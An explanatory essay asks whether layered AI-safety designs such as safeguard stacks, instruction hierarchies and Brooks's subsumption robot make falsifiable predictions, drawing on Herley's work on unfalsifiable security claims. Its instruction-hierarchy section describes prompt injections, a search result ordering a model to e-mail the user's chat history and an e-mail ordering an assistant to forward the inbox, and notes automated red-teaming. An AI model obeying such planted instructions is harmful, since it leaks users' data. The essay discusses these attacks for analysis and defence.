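# Do Layered Architectures for AI Safety Make Testable Predictions?

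## What is a layered architecture, and what does it claim?

A layered architecture divides a system into layers, each with its own function and a fixed relation to the others. The relation may be dependence (one layer needs another to work), priority (one layer overrides another) or sequence (one layer acts after another). Engineers build operating systems and robots this way. In AI safety, developers arrange the controls on an AI system in layers, usually hoping that no single failure will be enough to cause harm.

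Some proposals for layered architectures include the prediction that if a lower layer is compromised, the behaviour that the higher layers produce will also be lost. This is the collapse claim. A layer is compromised when any change, such as a fault, an attack or physical damage, stops it from doing its specified job. Whether the claim is true, or even testable, depends on what "layer" and "lower" mean in the particular system.

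In *On a 'Buzzword'* (1974), the software engineer David Parnas raised this problem about operating systems. He defined a hierarchy as a set of parts and a relation between them that contains no loops. Parts that don't have the relation to any other part are on level 0. Parts that have it to something on level 0, and to nothing higher, are on level 1, and so on. Any system fits this definition if one treats it as a single part on a single level. So the statement that a system has a hierarchical structure "carries no information at all" until the designer names the parts and the relation. Parnas examined several relations then in use, including "gives work to", "allocates memory to" and "can be accessed by", and found that they can sort the same system into different levels.

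One of these relations, "uses", comes close to the collapse claim. Program A uses program B if A calls B and A counts as incorrect when B does not function properly. Calling alone is not enough. Parnas's example is a program that must find the next odd number in a sequence, or call a program named DONE if there is none. Making the call completes its task, so a broken DONE does not make it incorrect. A later definition, in UC Irvine's *Hierarchy*, requires only that A need a working B in some situations, so A can use B and still work most of the time when B is broken.

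### Four kinds of layering

In some robots, the layers are behaviours ordered from simple to complex. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot whose lowest layer avoids objects, whose second layer wanders about, and whose third layer explores by heading for distant places. The wandering layer depends on the avoidance layer to work out where the obstacles are, and uses that result to adjust the robot's path.

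Developers may build a safeguard stack, a set of protective mechanisms used together, around a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which the reply turns down a dangerous request. They may also add classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless, often by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. In a simple stack, one classifier checks the user's message, the fine-tuned model may refuse to answer it, and another classifier checks the draft reply. A request for help with a weapon succeeds only if it gets past all three.

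Larger versions have been proposed. *AI Safety* (2026) places a model or agent, with any guardrails it already has, inside an assurance layer that may include independent supervisory models to estimate the consequences of an output or action. The next level up can then check this whole assembly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws preventive control as a row of steps: evaluate the system, limit its autonomy and access, authorise, monitor, intervene. It adds that the diagram organises these functions without fixing their order, since evaluation and monitoring repeat. The layers in a safeguard stack therefore form only a loose sequence.

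An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources from which a language model takes instructions, so that when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and the outputs of tools such as web search. The system message, also called the system prompt, sets the model's role and limits, and the user often never sees it. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a basketball team won last night, and one of the search results contains an order to e-mail the user's conversation history to a stranger. The model should report the score and ignore the order. This kind of attack is called a prompt injection, because it plants instructions in the model's input to subvert what the system's designer intended.

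OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a finer ranking with five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. The two documents use "system message" slightly differently. In Wallace and colleagues' paper, the developer of an application writes it, whereas in the Model Spec, OpenAI writes it and developers have their own level below. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples of conflicts. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request outranks a default policy against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb conflicts with rules that no user can override. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document around five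 values in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

Safety arguments have layers too. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use; its top claim rests on sub-claims, and those rest on evidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) is not a full safety case, but the argument in it has this shape. It concerns an AI that makes predictions behind a guardrail, and the guardrail releases a prediction only if doing so raises the estimated risk by no more than a set threshold. The argument for safety also needs a condition on the deployment as a whole: all the releases together may add only a limited amount to the log-odds of a specified event, compared with a system that never answers.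 (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not.)

The paper points out that the rule for single predictions does not guarantee that the condition on the whole is met, because many small, acceptable releases can add up. Suppose each release added 0.01 to the log-odds and the additions summed. A thousand releases would then add 10, which multiplies the odds of the event by about 22,000. The argument therefore needs a further sub-claim to connect the single release to the total. The layers in such an argument are related by support, a form of dependence between claims. If a sub-claim turns out to be false, the machine itself does not change and may go on behaving safely, but its operators have lost a reason to expect that it will.

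### What "lower" means

In the robot, the lower layer is the simpler behaviour that others build on. In a safety case, it is the sub-claim or evidence that supports the claim above it. Both uses fit the strict sense of a lower layer, which is one that other layers depend on.

An instruction hierarchy reverses this, because the lowest source is the least trusted and nothing above it is supposed to depend on it. For example, a system prompt applies whether or not the model opens a web page. In a safeguard stack, "lower" has hardly any meaning, because the filter that reads the reply acts after the filter that reads the request but is neither more basic nor more trusted.

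Multics, an early operating system that Parnas discusses, arranged its programs in rings, with the most privileged at the lowest level. That level controlled the most sensitive data and had unrestricted access to everything further out. Wallace and colleagues criticize language models for treating every instruction as though it ran in kernel mode, which gives a program full access to the machine. To fix this, they propose a hierarchy with the most privileged text at the top, the reverse of the order in Multics.

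The claim "if the lowest layer fails, the behaviour above it suffers" can therefore be right about one system and wrong about another. It should be true of the robot. A robot that has lost its avoidance layer may still set off in new directions, but it will run into things, and the higher layer was meant to make it wander without hitting things. The claim should be false of an instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues describe an e-mail assistant that opens a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the hierarchy works, the assistant carries on under its original instructions. A collapse would confirm the account of how the robot's layers fit together, but in the e-mail assistant it would show that the ranking had failed.

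In an instruction hierarchy, what a user may ask for and what a tool may contribute depend on the rules at the top. A model whose system message an attacker has rewritten is therefore a closer counterpart to a robot with broken obstacle avoidance than a model reading a hostile web page, because the layer that the others depend on has failed. The hierarchy also gives only limited protection against the web page. It ranks instructions, so a model can ignore every order on the page and still repeat a false basketball score from it.

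### Four claims about layers

People who propose layered designs make at least four different claims for them, and often run them together.

The collapse claim is the most dramatic, but a weaker, related claim is common in robotics. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, states that risks "rarely remain confined to their originating layer". A problem that spreads upward may degrade the higher behaviour, or make it dangerous, without destroying it, so evidence of spread is not by itself evidence of collapse.

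Graceful degradation is the claim that when part of a layered system fails, the system loses only some of its function and the remaining layers still produce sensible behaviour. Brooks claimed that when a higher layer cannot deliver a result in time, the layers beneath it carry on, and the robot is less competent but still behaves sensibly. His claim does not cover the loss of the lowest layer, which can make the same robot fail completely.

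The claim that failures are independent applies mainly to safeguard stacks. The chance that two events both occur is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has occurred*. One can multiply the two separate chances only if the first event does not change the chance of the second. The safety bounds in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) use conditional probabilities, one for the second layer given the first and one for the third given both. The paper argues that nobody can estimate these numbers independently unless the boundaries between layers are explicit.

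Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through, is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second classifier is a copy of the first, the joint miss rate is 10% and the copy adds nothing. The failure correlation φ places real pairs on this scale. It is 0 when failures on the same cases are uncorrelated and 1 when they always coincide. For miss rates p and q,

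joint miss rate = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If two layers each have a 10% miss rate, their joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times φ, the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%, more than five times the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

The independence assumption is more tempting when a stack has many layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how it can bring the probability of a safety failure down to 0.0000000001, the result for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The paper is about why that number may be wrong, which is that different safety techniques may fail under the same conditions. It uses the common Swiss cheese model of defence in depth, in which each layer is a slice and an accident happens only if the holes line up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents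 within the law, also multiplies the separate probabilities, but only on the stated condition that the safeguards fail independently. It spreads the safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. This variety is a reason to hope for a low φ, but φ has to be measured to know whether it is low.

Sufficiency is the claim that the layers together keep harm below some acceptable limit. Independence does not guarantee sufficiency, since independent safeguards may all be weak or may all guard against the wrong thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats an extra layer as valuable only if it addresses a relevant failure and avoids unnecessary shared weaknesses.

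The differences show up most plainly when a layer stops working.

| Claim | Prediction after the loss of one layer |
|---|---|
| Collapse | If the others depend on the lost layer, the behaviour they produce disappears. |
| Graceful degradation | Some function goes, and the remaining layers still produce sensible behaviour. |
| Independence of failures | The joint miss rate rises by a factor of one over the lost layer's own miss rate: tenfold if that layer missed 10%. |
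| Sufficiency | None, because the claim concerns the complete set. If the designer also claims spare protection, harm stays below the limit. |

Two layers cannot be independent if one collapses whenever the other fails. A designer who stacks filters wants them to fail independently, whereas the designer of a layered robot deliberately builds one layer on top of another, so that the upper layer depends on the lower.

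A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The claims in the first three rows of the table are falsifiable once someone specifies which layer is to fail and how to measure the result. The sufficiency claim is falsifiable only if it states a numerical limit, because almost any record of accidents is compatible with "enough" when no number is given.

Researchers can get the observations mainly by disabling a layer and comparing the system's behaviour before and after, or by red-teaming the system, which means having people or programs try to make it fail. Wallace and colleagues automated some of their red-teaming by training one language model to write prompt injections and rewarding it for confusing another. Switching off a filter and running a fixed set of harmful requests gives a miss rate for those requests. A red-teamer instead searches for a request that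 every layer will miss, and can find one even when the measured joint miss rate is very low.

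## When can a claim about layers be proved wrong?

A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has shown that its safeguards failed, but one who gives up hasn't shown that they work, because someone more inventive may still beat them. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, because of this asymmetry, no observation can disprove a claim that a protective measure is needed. His examples are mostly about passwords, but the argument applies to any claim of this kind, and the collapse claim often takes that form.

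### Sufficient and necessary measures

Herley, who works at Microsoft Research, defines Y as the set of all protections, such as the password on a bank account, for which no bad outcome will occur. Nobody has to define a bad outcome exactly, as long as people recognise one when it happens. If a thief guesses the password and empties the account, the password was not in Y. If nothing happens, the password may be in Y, or the thief may not have tried yet. Observation can therefore show that a password is outside Y but never that it is in Y, and Herley calls such a set untestable.

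Now let X be the set of passwords that follow some rule, such as having at least eight characters. Two claims about the rule are easy to confuse:

- The rule is sufficient: X ⊂ Y, so every password that follows it is safe.
- The rule is necessary: Y ⊂ X, so every safe password follows it.

One guessed eight-character password refutes the claim that having at least eight characters is sufficient to make a password safe. Refuting the claim that it is necessary would require a shorter password that is safe, but no observation can show that a password is safe. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that does not refute the claim, because a thief may still guess the password later.

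Assuming that some passwords are safe doesn't help, even if they are random and longer than 40 characters. Such passwords all follow the eight-character rule, so none of them can refute it. A rule that excluded them would conflict only with the assumption, since nobody has observed that they are safe.

Proof does no better than observation here. A proof that every secure password has some property must start from a premise that already describes every secure password. If we define a secure password as one with more than six characters, that length is necessary by definition, but this doesn't show whether people who follow the rule lose less money than people who don't.

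The same evidence supports both kinds of claim, so people can easily mistake a sufficient measure for a necessary one, and no later observation will reveal the mistake. For example, using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one from spreading to the others. Someone who treats this as necessary and has 100 accounts with 40-bit passwords must remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

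Security advice therefore tends to accumulate. A new attack is a reason to add a measure, but no observation shows that an old measure was unnecessary. Herley told the engineering society IEEE that experts had got much of their password advice wrong and had taken decades to find out (*Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, 2017). He recommended asking what evidence would change one's mind.

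### Design goals and claims of improvement

A designer can replace "safe for ever" with a list of goals, such as resisting every attack the design team has thought of. Anyone can check whether a system meets the goals. The claim that meeting them is enough to prevent harm can also be proved wrong, because an attack the designer never considered may succeed. But the claim that a safe system *must* meet them still can't be proved wrong, because the counterexample would again have to be a system that somebody knows will stay safe, this time without meeting the goals.

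Even very careful designers have missed a route of attack. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of formal proof for 8,700 lines of code to show that secret information could not leak. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in how long a program takes to run, appeared four years later. The proof had not shown that running times were independent of the secrets.

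Another option is to call a system insecure if harm *can* happen, whether or not it ever does. Designers then try to prove from assumptions about attackers that harm is impossible. If they assume that attackers cannot solve a certain mathematical problem, a successful attack will show that they were wrong. But no observation can refute the assumption that attackers can get hold of a file of encoded passwords, because an attacker who has never done so might still be able to. Herley points out that designers derive what is sufficient from attackers' limits and what is necessary from attackers' abilities. Claims of necessity therefore rest on the assumptions that nobody can refute.

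Many practitioners make only the milder claim that a measure improves security. To test it, researchers could compare people who use the measure with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, defenders of the measure can reasonably reply that it may help only in an emergency that didn't occur during the study, that attackers may have an easier route for now, or that the attack may be too rare for the study to detect. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a group of a million unprotected users will see no cases in about 37% of years.

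Any of these replies may be true, but if defenders can always give one of them, no result counts against the measure. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. Lifeboats should make a difference when the ship sinks, and a back-up filter in a safeguard stack should make one when the other layers have let a harmful request through. If the filter stops none of those requests, the claim that it helps under that condition is false. The condition must also be definite. Herley gives "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a bad example, because defenders can always object that the attacker was not motivated enough.

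### Making the collapse claim refutable

"If the lower layer is compromised, safety is lost" is a claim of necessity. It means that every system that stays safe has an intact lower layer. In Herley's notation, X is now the set of systems with an intact lower layer and Y is the set of systems that will stay safe. A counterexample would be a system that has a broken lower layer and will never cause harm. A system that has run safely for five years with a broken lower layer is not a counterexample, since it may fail in the sixth. The claim sets no time limit, so no observation can refute it. Changing "is lost" to "can be lost" weakens the claim further, because it then means only that whatever the lower layer does not prevent might happen.

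A claim about behaviour is easier to prove wrong than a claim about safety, because people can see whether a robot hits the furniture. But its defenders can still avoid being proved wrong by predicting a collapse without saying when, or by calling any small deterioration a collapse. To rule this out, they have to specify five things. The table's example is an invented test of a robot whose higher layer steers it across a room and depends on a lower layer to avoid obstacles.

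| Part of the claim | Example | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The obstacle-avoidance layer | "That was not really the lower layer." |
| Intervention | An engineer disconnects the layer's output | "The layer was not really compromised." |
| Behaviour | The robot crosses a furnished room without touching anything | "We meant some other behaviour." |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 run in 10 succeeds, against 9 in 10 before | "It got a little worse, so it collapsed." |
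| Period | Runs in the first hour after the disconnection | "It will collapse eventually." |

If the robot still succeeds in four runs out of ten, the claim in the table is false. Losing more than half its performance may be a good reason not to use the robot, but the claim predicted a larger loss. The choice of behaviour matters as much as the threshold. If the robot keeps setting off in new directions and bumping into chairs, the claim that movement collapses is false, but the result supports the claim that safe movement collapses.

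Reliability engineers already use part of this form. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, quote the standard definition of reliability, which concerns performing "required functions under stated conditions for a specified period of time". This definition covers the behaviour, conditions and period. A claim about layers also has to specify the layer and how much loss counts as collapse.

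The drawback is that a failed prediction refutes only a narrow claim. If a prediction about the first hour fails, its author can make another about the first month. That is allowed, but the second prediction is a new claim, and other people can see that it replaces one that failed.

### Redefining the layer and blaming the test

A claim in five parts can still become impossible to refute if its author redefines its terms after the test. If the robot crosses the room with its avoidance layer disconnected, the author may answer that avoidance was never the true lower layer, which is whatever the higher behaviour needs. Under that definition the collapse claim cannot fail, so it no longer predicts anything about robots. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the old joke about the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in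 his porridge. Every Scotsman who leaves out the sugar is counted as support for the claim, even though anyone who adds it would have been dismissed as not a true Scotsman.

Parnas's "uses" relation comes close to this problem, because dependence is part of its definition. If program A uses program B, the statement "if B fails, A becomes incorrect" is true by definition. But an experiment can still show whether two particular programs have the relation. For example, a designer who says "wandering uses avoidance" is making a claim about a robot, which we can check by disconnecting the avoidance layer.

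The other way to protect a theory from a failed prediction is to blame an auxiliary assumption. Predictions usually follow from a theory T only when it is combined with assumptions A about the equipment, the measurement and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, it follows only that T and A are not both true, so someone who wants to keep T can give up part of A. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Herley and van Oorschot illustrate it with a fossil rabbit in Precambrian rock, an often-cited example of a discovery that would refute evolution. A biologist who was shown one could question how the fossil formed or whether the rock was dated accurately.

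If the prediction about the robot fails, someone defending the claim might say that the engineer cut the wrong wire, that the room was too empty for a collision, or that the higher layer kept its own copy of the obstacle map. These explanations are worth checking, because one failed prediction shouldn't force researchers to abandon a theory. But researchers also shouldn't be allowed to explain away failed predictions indefinitely.

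The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a legitimate rescue from an evasion. A rescue is progressive if the amended theory makes predictions that the old one did not, and at least some of them turn out to be true. It is degenerating if it only explains away the failure. For example, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They used this idea to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but they never found it.

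By this test, blaming a second copy of the obstacle map is legitimate if it leads to a further prediction that turns out to be correct, such as that the robot will crash once the engineer removes both copies. If nobody can say where the second copy is or how to remove it, the excuse only protects the claim from being proved wrong.

Böhme borrows a related idea from Lakatos's work on mathematics, that theorems improve through counterexamples. He recommends that security researchers find evidence against a protected system, repair both the system and the method that was supposed to protect it, and repeat the process. For seL4, the repair is to require that running time not depend on secrets. This is more than an excuse, because it gives researchers new things to test. Böhme's examples include whether the processor runs ahead along branches that depend on a secret. However, his procedure starts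 from successful attacks, which can show only that protection was insufficient. Repeating it will add requirements without revealing which of the old ones were unnecessary, so the list of requirements that worried Herley will keep growing.

### Doubts about Popper's standard

The demand for refutable claims comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory compatible with every possible event is not scientific. Some security researchers doubt that their field can meet this standard, and Herley and van Oorschot collect the usual reasons. One is that attackers invent new ways to defeat better software, whereas storms do not adapt to defeat better bridges. Another is that security has no lasting laws like those of physics. A third is that software changes so fast that a finding about this year's browser may not hold for next year's.

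They reply that Popper's criterion never required fixed laws or passive subject matter. Biologists study organisms under attack and rarely use universal laws, yet nobody considers biology unscientific for that reason. According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), every security claim has a lifetime, because it concerns a given system and a given model of attack, and researchers may later have to refine that model. This is a good reason to include a date and an attack model in a claim, but not to exempt the claim from testing.

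Cryptographers have a different objection. Herley and van Oorschot quote Hugo Krawczyk's view that only a mathematical model, not measurement, can show that attacks on a design are infeasible. Herley and van Oorschot agree that measurement can't show this, but they deny that a proof can, because attackers target the real system, which the proof doesn't cover, and the history of seL4 supports them.

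Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) go further and reject falsification as outdated in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They follow the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists reason more from shared examples of good work than from logical statements that a single observation could contradict. They also complain that Popper gave no advice on how to design a reliable observation, which matters more to a working researcher. They prefer to explain phenomena by their mechanisms and to establish causes by intervention and statistics.

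Popper's critics have a point about all-or-nothing verdicts. Suppose a claim predicts that a robot's success rate will collapse to one run in ten or lower when a layer is disconnected. If the rate falls from nine in ten to two in ten, the claim is strictly false, but the size of the drop is the most useful result, and researchers should report it whatever the verdict. Apart from this dispute over verdicts, Popper's critics and defenders agree on most of the method. Neither side has any use for a claim that fits every possible result, and both would test a layered system in much the same way, by breaking a layer and measuring what changes.

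Herley and van Oorschot admit that the boundary between testable and untestable claims is not always clear. Popper once called Darwinism untestable, then changed his mind. They also describe a stricter standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, the severe test, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. If a robot crashes in a room so crowded that it would have crashed anyway, the crash is not a severe test of the collapse claim.

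### The eleven-layer failure stack

A published account of layers can be far from a testable claim, and Lin and Zhang's framework is an example. They divide an AI system into eleven layers, numbered from the bottom: hardware, power and energy, system software, AI frameworks (the programming libraries used to build models), models, data, applications, execution, monitoring, learning and the AI agent. For each layer they list typical failures and say how these can affect other layers. For example, a memory error in the hardware can silently corrupt a model, which then misclassifies its inputs.

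Xing and Lin (2025) state the dependence more strongly in a companion chapter, *Looking Forward*. They call the upper layers "inherently contingent" on the lower ones and conclude that upward cascades "may occur more likely" than downward ones.

Neither chapter gives a threshold for how much damage has to spread before it counts as a cascade. Lin and Zhang instead score how much attention each layer gets in reliability work, from 1 to 5, and how many reliability issues a person has considered, from 0 to 47. At two conferences in 2025, most participants scored below 20 on the second measure. Xing and Lin mention uncertainty thresholds above which a system should not rely on a model's output, but those are for triggering a safeguard.

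The framework also allows failures to spread in any direction, since Lin and Zhang describe bottom-up cascades, top-down cascades and feedback loops. Their main example of a bottom-up cascade begins with noisy sensor data in layer 6, which makes the model in layer 5 less accurate, which misleads the application in layer 7. By their own numbering, the first step goes down. It goes up only if "lower" means the layer that others depend on, in which case data belongs beneath the models. Because the framework allows every direction and its numbering doesn't establish which direction is up, no pattern of failures would contradict it.

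This matters if someone cites the stack as evidence that compromising a lower layer brings down everything above it, but hardly matters if engineers use the stack as a checklist of possible failures, which is much of its purpose. Xing and Lin's comparison of upward and downward cascades could become a testable prediction, for example that in a named group of systems over one year, most failures that cross between layers start in the layer that the other depends on. Xing and Lin recommend mapping those dependencies and deliberately injecting tool failures, which could supply the counts needed to test the prediction.

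### The consistency index in "AI Integrity"

In *AI Integrity* (2026), Seulki Lee, founder of the AI Integrity Organization in Geneva, does give a number. Lee describes a model's reasoning as an "Authority Stack" of four layers. Layer 4 is the model's ranking of values, layer 3 the kinds of evidence it accepts, layer 2 the sources it trusts, and layer 1 the data it selects. Higher layers constrain lower ones, so the layer that the rest depend on is at the top.

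Lee measures layers 4, 3 and 2 separately by having a model make many choices between two options. Lee then uses mapping rules to predict, from the model's values, which evidence and sources it will prefer. The Cascade Consistency Index measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well these predictions agree with the model's choices. Lee treats 0.5 as chance and anything above it as "cascade operating", and writes that the cascade model needs revision if the index is consistently near 0.5. The research plan scheduled the first values for the third quarter of 2026. Under the plan, the evidence layer counts as a success if the index exceeds 0.60 in at least three of seven professional domains.

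This improves on the failure stack because a possible result would count against the theory. However, the criterion is generous, since the study could still succeed with an index of 0.5 in four of the seven domains. Lee also does not define "near" or "consistently", or explain how to interpret values well below 0.5. Such values would be interesting because reliably wrong predictions would suggest that the layers are related in the opposite way from what the rules assume.

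A high index would also be weak evidence for the layering, because models may share preferences that have nothing to do with their values. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, reports about 397,000 choices by seven models, all of which ranked popular consensus last among ten kinds of evidence. Ten kinds make 45 pairs, nine of which include popular consensus. Suppose the index is the share of pairs predicted correctly, and the rules correctly predict that popular consensus loses all nine of its pairs for every model. If the rules do no better than a coin toss on the other 36 pairs, they will get about 18 right, for a total of about 27 out of 45, or 0.60. The index would then reach the edge of the success criterion even though the model's values contributed nothing to it.

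A low index, however, would not by itself refute the cascade, because Lee could keep it and replace the mapping rules, which are an auxiliary assumption. By Lakatos's test, this change would be legitimate if the new rules predicted choices that nobody had used to write them.

Lee could also blame the models rather than the theory. The risk framework includes a warning for any model that ranks security first among its values but does not rank government or institutional sources first. Four of the seven models rank security first. Two of these rank government sources highest, one ranks the people affected highest, and one ranks academic sources highest, so it avoids the warning only if a university counts as an institution. Lee treats such a mismatch as a sign that the model reasons incoherently. It might equally be a sign that values do not determine trust in sources, and Lee does not say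 how many models would have to show the mismatch before it counted against the theory.

The index tests whether a model's answers about values, evidence and sources fit together according to the rules, but not whether one layer depends on another. Lee acknowledges this, calling the cascade an analytical framework rather than a causal claim and noting that in practice the training data shape the values. A model could score highly because the same training produced all three sets of preferences, even if none depends on the others. Testing the layering would require changing a model's values, for instance by fine-tuning, and seeing whether its preferences for evidence and sources changed as the rules predict.

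## What have experiments on layered robots and animal brains shown?

Experiments on robots and animals can test layering more directly than Lee's index, because an experimenter can remove part of the control system and observe what the rest can still do. Roboticists have built layered controllers since the 1980s, and physiologists began cutting through animal brains long before that. Most of the experiments removed higher layers, so they tested graceful degradation. Few damaged a lower layer while leaving the higher ones intact, which is necessary to test the collapse claim.

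### The subsumption architecture

In the early 1980s, designers usually built a mobile robot's controller as a chain of parts. One part sensed, the next turned the readings into a model of the world, and others planned, carried out the plan and drove the motors. The robot could do nothing until every part existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding objects (level 0), wandering (level 1) and exploring (level 2). The higher levels include making maps, noticing changes and carrying out plans that alter the world. By the time of the paper, Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

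The designer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The designer then adds a second layer, which together with the first gives the robot the competence of level 1, and adds further layers in the same way. Brooks named this the subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

Each layer consists of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to the messages it receives. Modules have a little memory for data but don't share it. They send each other messages along "wires" and don't confirm receipt, so messages often get lost.

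A higher layer can read the messages inside a lower one and interfere with them in two ways. Suppression blocks a module's usual input messages and substitutes one from the higher layer. Inhibition blocks a module's output messages without replacing them. Both effects end after a set time unless the higher layer keeps sending messages. The lower layer keeps running without detecting the interference.

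### How exploring overrides wandering

On level 0, a module named Sonar turns the readings of twelve sonar sensors into a map of nearby obstacles. Feelforce treats each obstacle as a force that pushes the robot away, with closer obstacles pushing harder, and adds the forces together. Runaway steers the robot away when the total becomes large. Collide uses the same map to halt the robot if something is dead ahead. Two more modules, Turn and Forward, pass commands to the motors.

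Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid combines that heading with the total push from Feelforce and sends the adjusted heading to Turn, where it suppresses any command from Runaway.

Level 2 looks for a distant place to visit, and its Pathplan module works out how to get there. Pathplan sends its headings to Avoid rather than to the motors, and they suppress the headings from Wander. Exploring overrides wandering only at this point, so Feelforce still reports obstacles, Avoid still steers the robot around them, and Collide can still halt it.

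Brooks showed this in a simulation in which he gave the robot two corridors to follow. The robot did not wander while it followed them, but it still went around a square obstacle in its way. It missed its goals slightly because the simulator added errors of up to 5% to each movement, and it then went back to wandering. The physical robot also detoured around people who walked in front of it, and still reached its destination.

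### Two predictions

The first prediction, made by Brooks himself, is that the system degrades gracefully when a higher layer fails to produce results. He reasons that a higher layer can interfere only by sending messages, so when it stops sending them, the messages of the layer below get through again.

His robot passed a simple version of this test while he was building it. With level 0 alone, it found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. Because Brooks never altered a finished layer, each stage of construction shows how the robot would behave if every layer added later stopped working.

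The argument covers a higher layer that stops sending commands, but not one that keeps sending bad ones. If a fault made Avoid send "straight ahead" repeatedly, Avoid would suppress Runaway for as long as the fault lasted. Collide could still halt the robot, but only because Brooks gave it a separate wire that Avoid does not suppress. The architecture's rules do not require that wire.

The second prediction, the collapse claim, is that the higher levels fail without the lower ones. Brooks does not state it, but it follows from his remark that the first layer achieves level 1 "with the aid of the zeroth". He adds that the first layer relies to a large degree on level 0's aversion to hitting obstacles. He reports no run in which he disabled level 0 and left level 1 working, but he describes the wiring and the program for Avoid in enough detail to work out what should happen if level 0 were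 disabled in a robot with levels 0 and 1.

| Fault in level 0 | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Feelforce stops sending messages | The robot stands still, because Avoid waits for a new message from both Feelforce and Wander before it issues a command. |
| Feelforce always reports a push of zero | The robot heads straight for obstacles, and Collide halts it in front of them. |
| Sonar always reports an empty room | The robot drives into things, because Feelforce and Collide both use the map from Sonar. |
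| Turn stops working | The robot stands still, although Wander and Avoid go on choosing headings. |

All four faults compromise level 0, but only the third causes the collisions expected of a robot without obstacle avoidance. Two of the others stop the robot from moving at all, which counts as a collapse if the claim is about wandering and as perfect safety if it is about collisions. The second fault leaves the robot clumsy but fairly safe. A prediction about "losing the avoidance layer" therefore has to specify the fault as well as the layer, which is why the intervention was one of the five parts of a refutable claim.

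### Building larger controllers

Researchers who tried to build bigger systems on Brooks's plan found that designers could not always leave a finished layer alone. Hartley and Pipitone (1991), whom Gat quotes at length in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, used the architecture to control a simulated aircraft. Their main complaint was that it is not modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so designers cannot work on them independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, meant redesigning the whole controller.

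This shows that higher layers depend on lower ones, but not quite in the way the collapse claim describes. A changed lower layer may cause trouble above it even if it still does its specified job, or does it better, because the designer tuned the higher layers to details of the old one. Hartley and Pipitone were also describing the work that a change makes for a designer, and a controller that needs redesigning has not necessarily lost all its behaviour.

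Hartley and Pipitone also found that deciding which of two behaviours was higher could be completely artificial, and that the lower one should sometimes take priority. For example, an aircraft about to stall should recover before it resumes its route. In Brooks's scheme, a higher layer takes priority wherever it suppresses a lower one, so the same ordering determines both which layers build on others and which take priority. Hartley and Pipitone's experience suggests that designers need to decide these separately.

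Arnold (1989), in *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, built a simulator and two sample layers of behaviour and came to related concerns about duplicated code, the complexity of large systems, and how well the architecture supports abstract reasoning. Like Hartley and Pipitone's complaint, these concerns are about the difficulty of design, and they do not establish what happens when a layer fails in a finished robot.

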